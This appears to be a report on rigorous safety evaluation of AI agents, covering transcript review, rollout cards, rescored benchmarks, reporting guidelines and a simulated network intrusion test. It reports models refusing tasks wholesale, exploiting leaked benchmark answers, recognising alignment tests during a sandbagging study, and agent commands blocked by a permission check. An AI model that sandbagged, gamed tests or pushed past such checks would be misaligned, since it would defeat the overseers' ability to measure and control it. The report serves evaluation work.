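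*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a simple search for every "command not found" message that lists the missing programs. If an agent fails to break into a network because the usual scanning program isn't installed, that is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that labels what the agent is doing at each stage and links each label to the original text. Its analysis of an AI research task also marks where the scaffold replaced earlier text with a summary, which would help an evaluator see whether the agent's behavior changed afterward.

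Large transcript reviews have found problems that a score would hide. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec of UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks, which would make it look less capable than it was. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al., 2025) collected 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks. Mohl and colleagues report that a review of its transcripts found a scaffold that leaked data to the agent.

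A transcript shows only what the harness recorded, so if the harness clips a force or drops a crashed run without logging that it did so, the transcript will look normal. Transcript review therefore works best after the evaluator has added the missing logs.

### Rollout cards

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if the evaluator publishes enough of the record. Masters and colleagues propose a format called a *rollout card*, which contains the rollout record and every reporting rule behind a published score. The record includes failures and cancellations as ordinary events, so that a crash still appears in the log.

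Each reporting rule comes with a *drops manifest*, which lists the data the rule used, the runs it excluded and the categories it merged. In the server example, the manifest for the 1.2% figure might show that the rule used only the last attempt at each run, excluded 25 earlier attempts that crashed, and merged "grader error" with "no harm". A reader would then know where to look for harm the figure may have missed.

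ERGON, the software that Masters and colleagues released with the format, automatically logs which parts of the record a scoring program reads. People still have to explain what it means that the program skips some of the other parts. For example, a scoring program that ignores timing can measure total reward but can't detect whether a robot reacted too slowly.

To show why the reporting rule matters, Masters and colleagues rescored existing results without running any agents again.

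| Benchmark | What they changed | Largest difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science questions) | How the code runs or extracts answers | 0.6 and 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing solutions count as failures | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or an AI judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | Grading the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
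| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | Passing with an above-median result or only with a gold medal | 20.9 |

The 20.9-point difference is the largest but probably the least surprising. It is the gap between the share of submissions that beat the median (34.2%) and the share that earned a gold medal (13.3%), which nobody would expect to be equal. The τ-bench result is more worrying, because both graders are supposed to judge whether the agent did its job, yet switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

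For swallowed errors, the relevant result is the 2.3-point change in the gap between the two GPT-4o scaffolds mentioned earlier, which were tested on SWE-bench. One scaffold left far more tasks without a solution than the other. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing solutions counted as failures and 13.3 points when they were excluded.

Masters and colleagues could only use benchmarks with public results that at least two existing rules could score, so the benchmarks aren't a random sample. All five comparisons measure ability, so they don't show how much safety scores would change. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that rollout cards can't stop an evaluator from choosing the most flattering metric. The cards do make that choice visible, so others can calculate a different metric.

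### What existing guidelines ask for

OpenAI's playbook lists six things to report: the claim, the content of the tasks, the system under test, the budget, the methods for drawing out the agent's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. The budget includes turns, tokens, retries, running time and cost. Where possible, OpenAI also wants the expected cost per success, because an attacker can keep trying if each attempt is cheap.

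METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell by more than half once METR excluded exploits, which shows why the last item belongs on the list. OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the evaluator disqualified and why, so readers can judge the adjustment themselves.

Reassuring results need the same checks. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. This makes the result weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

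OpenAI's list doesn't mention crashed runs, resets or how often a limit stopped the agent. A footnote says that the playbook doesn't try to resolve how to test for misalignment or for a model's inclination to do harm. This is a large gap for safety evaluators. If a harness may be limiting an agent's performance in a capability test, the evaluator can improve the tools, increase the budget and report the result as a lower bound. But a better scaffold doesn't have a predictable effect on misbehavior, because it might help an agent notice a danger or cause more damage.

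Other guidelines have different gaps. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. It applies to agents as well as language models, but only to automated benchmarks. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that leaves out both agent evaluations and tests of safeguards. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and a protocol from METR, among others.

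The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers flaws in the tests in more detail. Mohl and colleagues describe its 43 criteria: 10 cover whether an agent needs the tested ability to pass a task, 20 cover whether a positive score means that the agent succeeded, and 13 cover reporting. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to find file-system problems that could give agents the answers in one benchmark, and broken website links in another. A safety evaluator can adapt the second group of criteria to check whether a "no harm" score means that the agent behaved safely.

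### Disclosing conditions and a setup error

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a good example of how to disclose a test's conditions. OpenAI's models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses, and recover an administrator's scrambled password. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

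EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last of GPT-6 Astra's 12. GPT-6 Astra's success rate over all 12 would be either 92% or 100%, depending on how that run would have ended, so the missing result makes little difference.

AISI also disclosed many of the conditions, which Zorz (2026) summarizes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The second column below gives their likely effects.

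| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Attacks succeed more often than in public use |
| No security team or AI responded to the attack | The network is easier to break into |
| Windows protections for stored passwords were off, because they worked poorly in the simulation | The network is easier to break into |
| The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later | The network is easier to break into |
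| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | The network is easier to break into |
| The models had no human help, and the scaffold and budget could have been better | A skilled attacker might do better |

AISI had intended the models to take over an outer machine first, but the router error in the setup let them reach protected services inside the network without doing so. Because AISI disclosed this, readers know the result doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from the intended starting point. Repeating the test with the router fixed would show how much the error helped the models.

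A setup error that makes an attack harder is more dangerous for a safety evaluation, because the model's failure looks like a lack of ability. If the router had blocked all of the models' traffic, every run would have failed. Two models did break into the network, which helps rule out this explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, and makes its failures better evidence of its limits than they would be alone.

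### Costs and risks

Testing a harness this thoroughly is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Testing seven interventions with 12 runs each would cost about $14,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median. A government institute can afford that, but a university group might not be able to.

Human review can take longer than the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if only 1% were new text that a person needed to read, that would be about 550,000 words, or 37 hours of reading at a normal speed. An evaluator with a small budget could start with the interventions that fired in the most runs, and read only the parts of the transcripts just before and after each one.

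Publishing transcripts allows others to recheck results when someone finds a flaw in the benchmark. The SWE-bench repository hosts the logs behind its leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could find solutions in the code's version history, they could check which results this had affected.

But publishing transcripts can also leak the answers. CAISI cites an experiment by Scale AI, a company that tests models, in which models looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were hosted, lowered performance by about 15%. Attackers could also learn working methods from the transcripts of a test like Zero Energy. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of transcripts, or at least the settings and review methods. Researchers can use a rollout card to state that the full record is redacted, restricted or unavailable, and why.

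An evaluator who can't publish transcripts can usually still publish a table of the interventions and their effects, because the table contains no solutions or attack methods.

### A reporting table

Here is a completed table for the server-maintenance agent. The permission check is part of the product, so we leave it on when measuring the main harm rate.

| Intervention | Setting | How often it fired | Effect when changed | Treatment in the score |
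|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Blocks commands that touch customer records | 210 times, in 70 runs | 41 more harmful runs when the first blocked command goes through | Reported separately |
| Turn limit | 100 turns | 60 runs | 5 more harmful runs by 1,600 turns | Added to the harm rate |
| Retry after a crash | Up to 3 times | 25 runs | 8 more harmful runs when the crashed attempts count | Added to the harm rate |
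| Grader error | Counts as no harm | 10 runs | 3 more harmful runs after repairing the grader | Added to the harm rate |
| Reset | New container for each run | All 500 runs | Harm in 18 of 200 tasks, in 10 series without resets | Reported separately |
| Shortened log | Cuts tool output after 10,000 characters | 140 runs | No change when reviewers read the full output | None needed |

If no run appears in more than one row, the turn limit, retries and grader errors hid 16 harmful runs. Adding them to the original 6 gives 22, so the harm rate with the permission check on is 4.4% instead of 1.2%. Without the check, the other 41 runs would raise it to 12.6%. The harm rate without resets was 9%, but that figure is much less certain because it comes from only 10 separate series.
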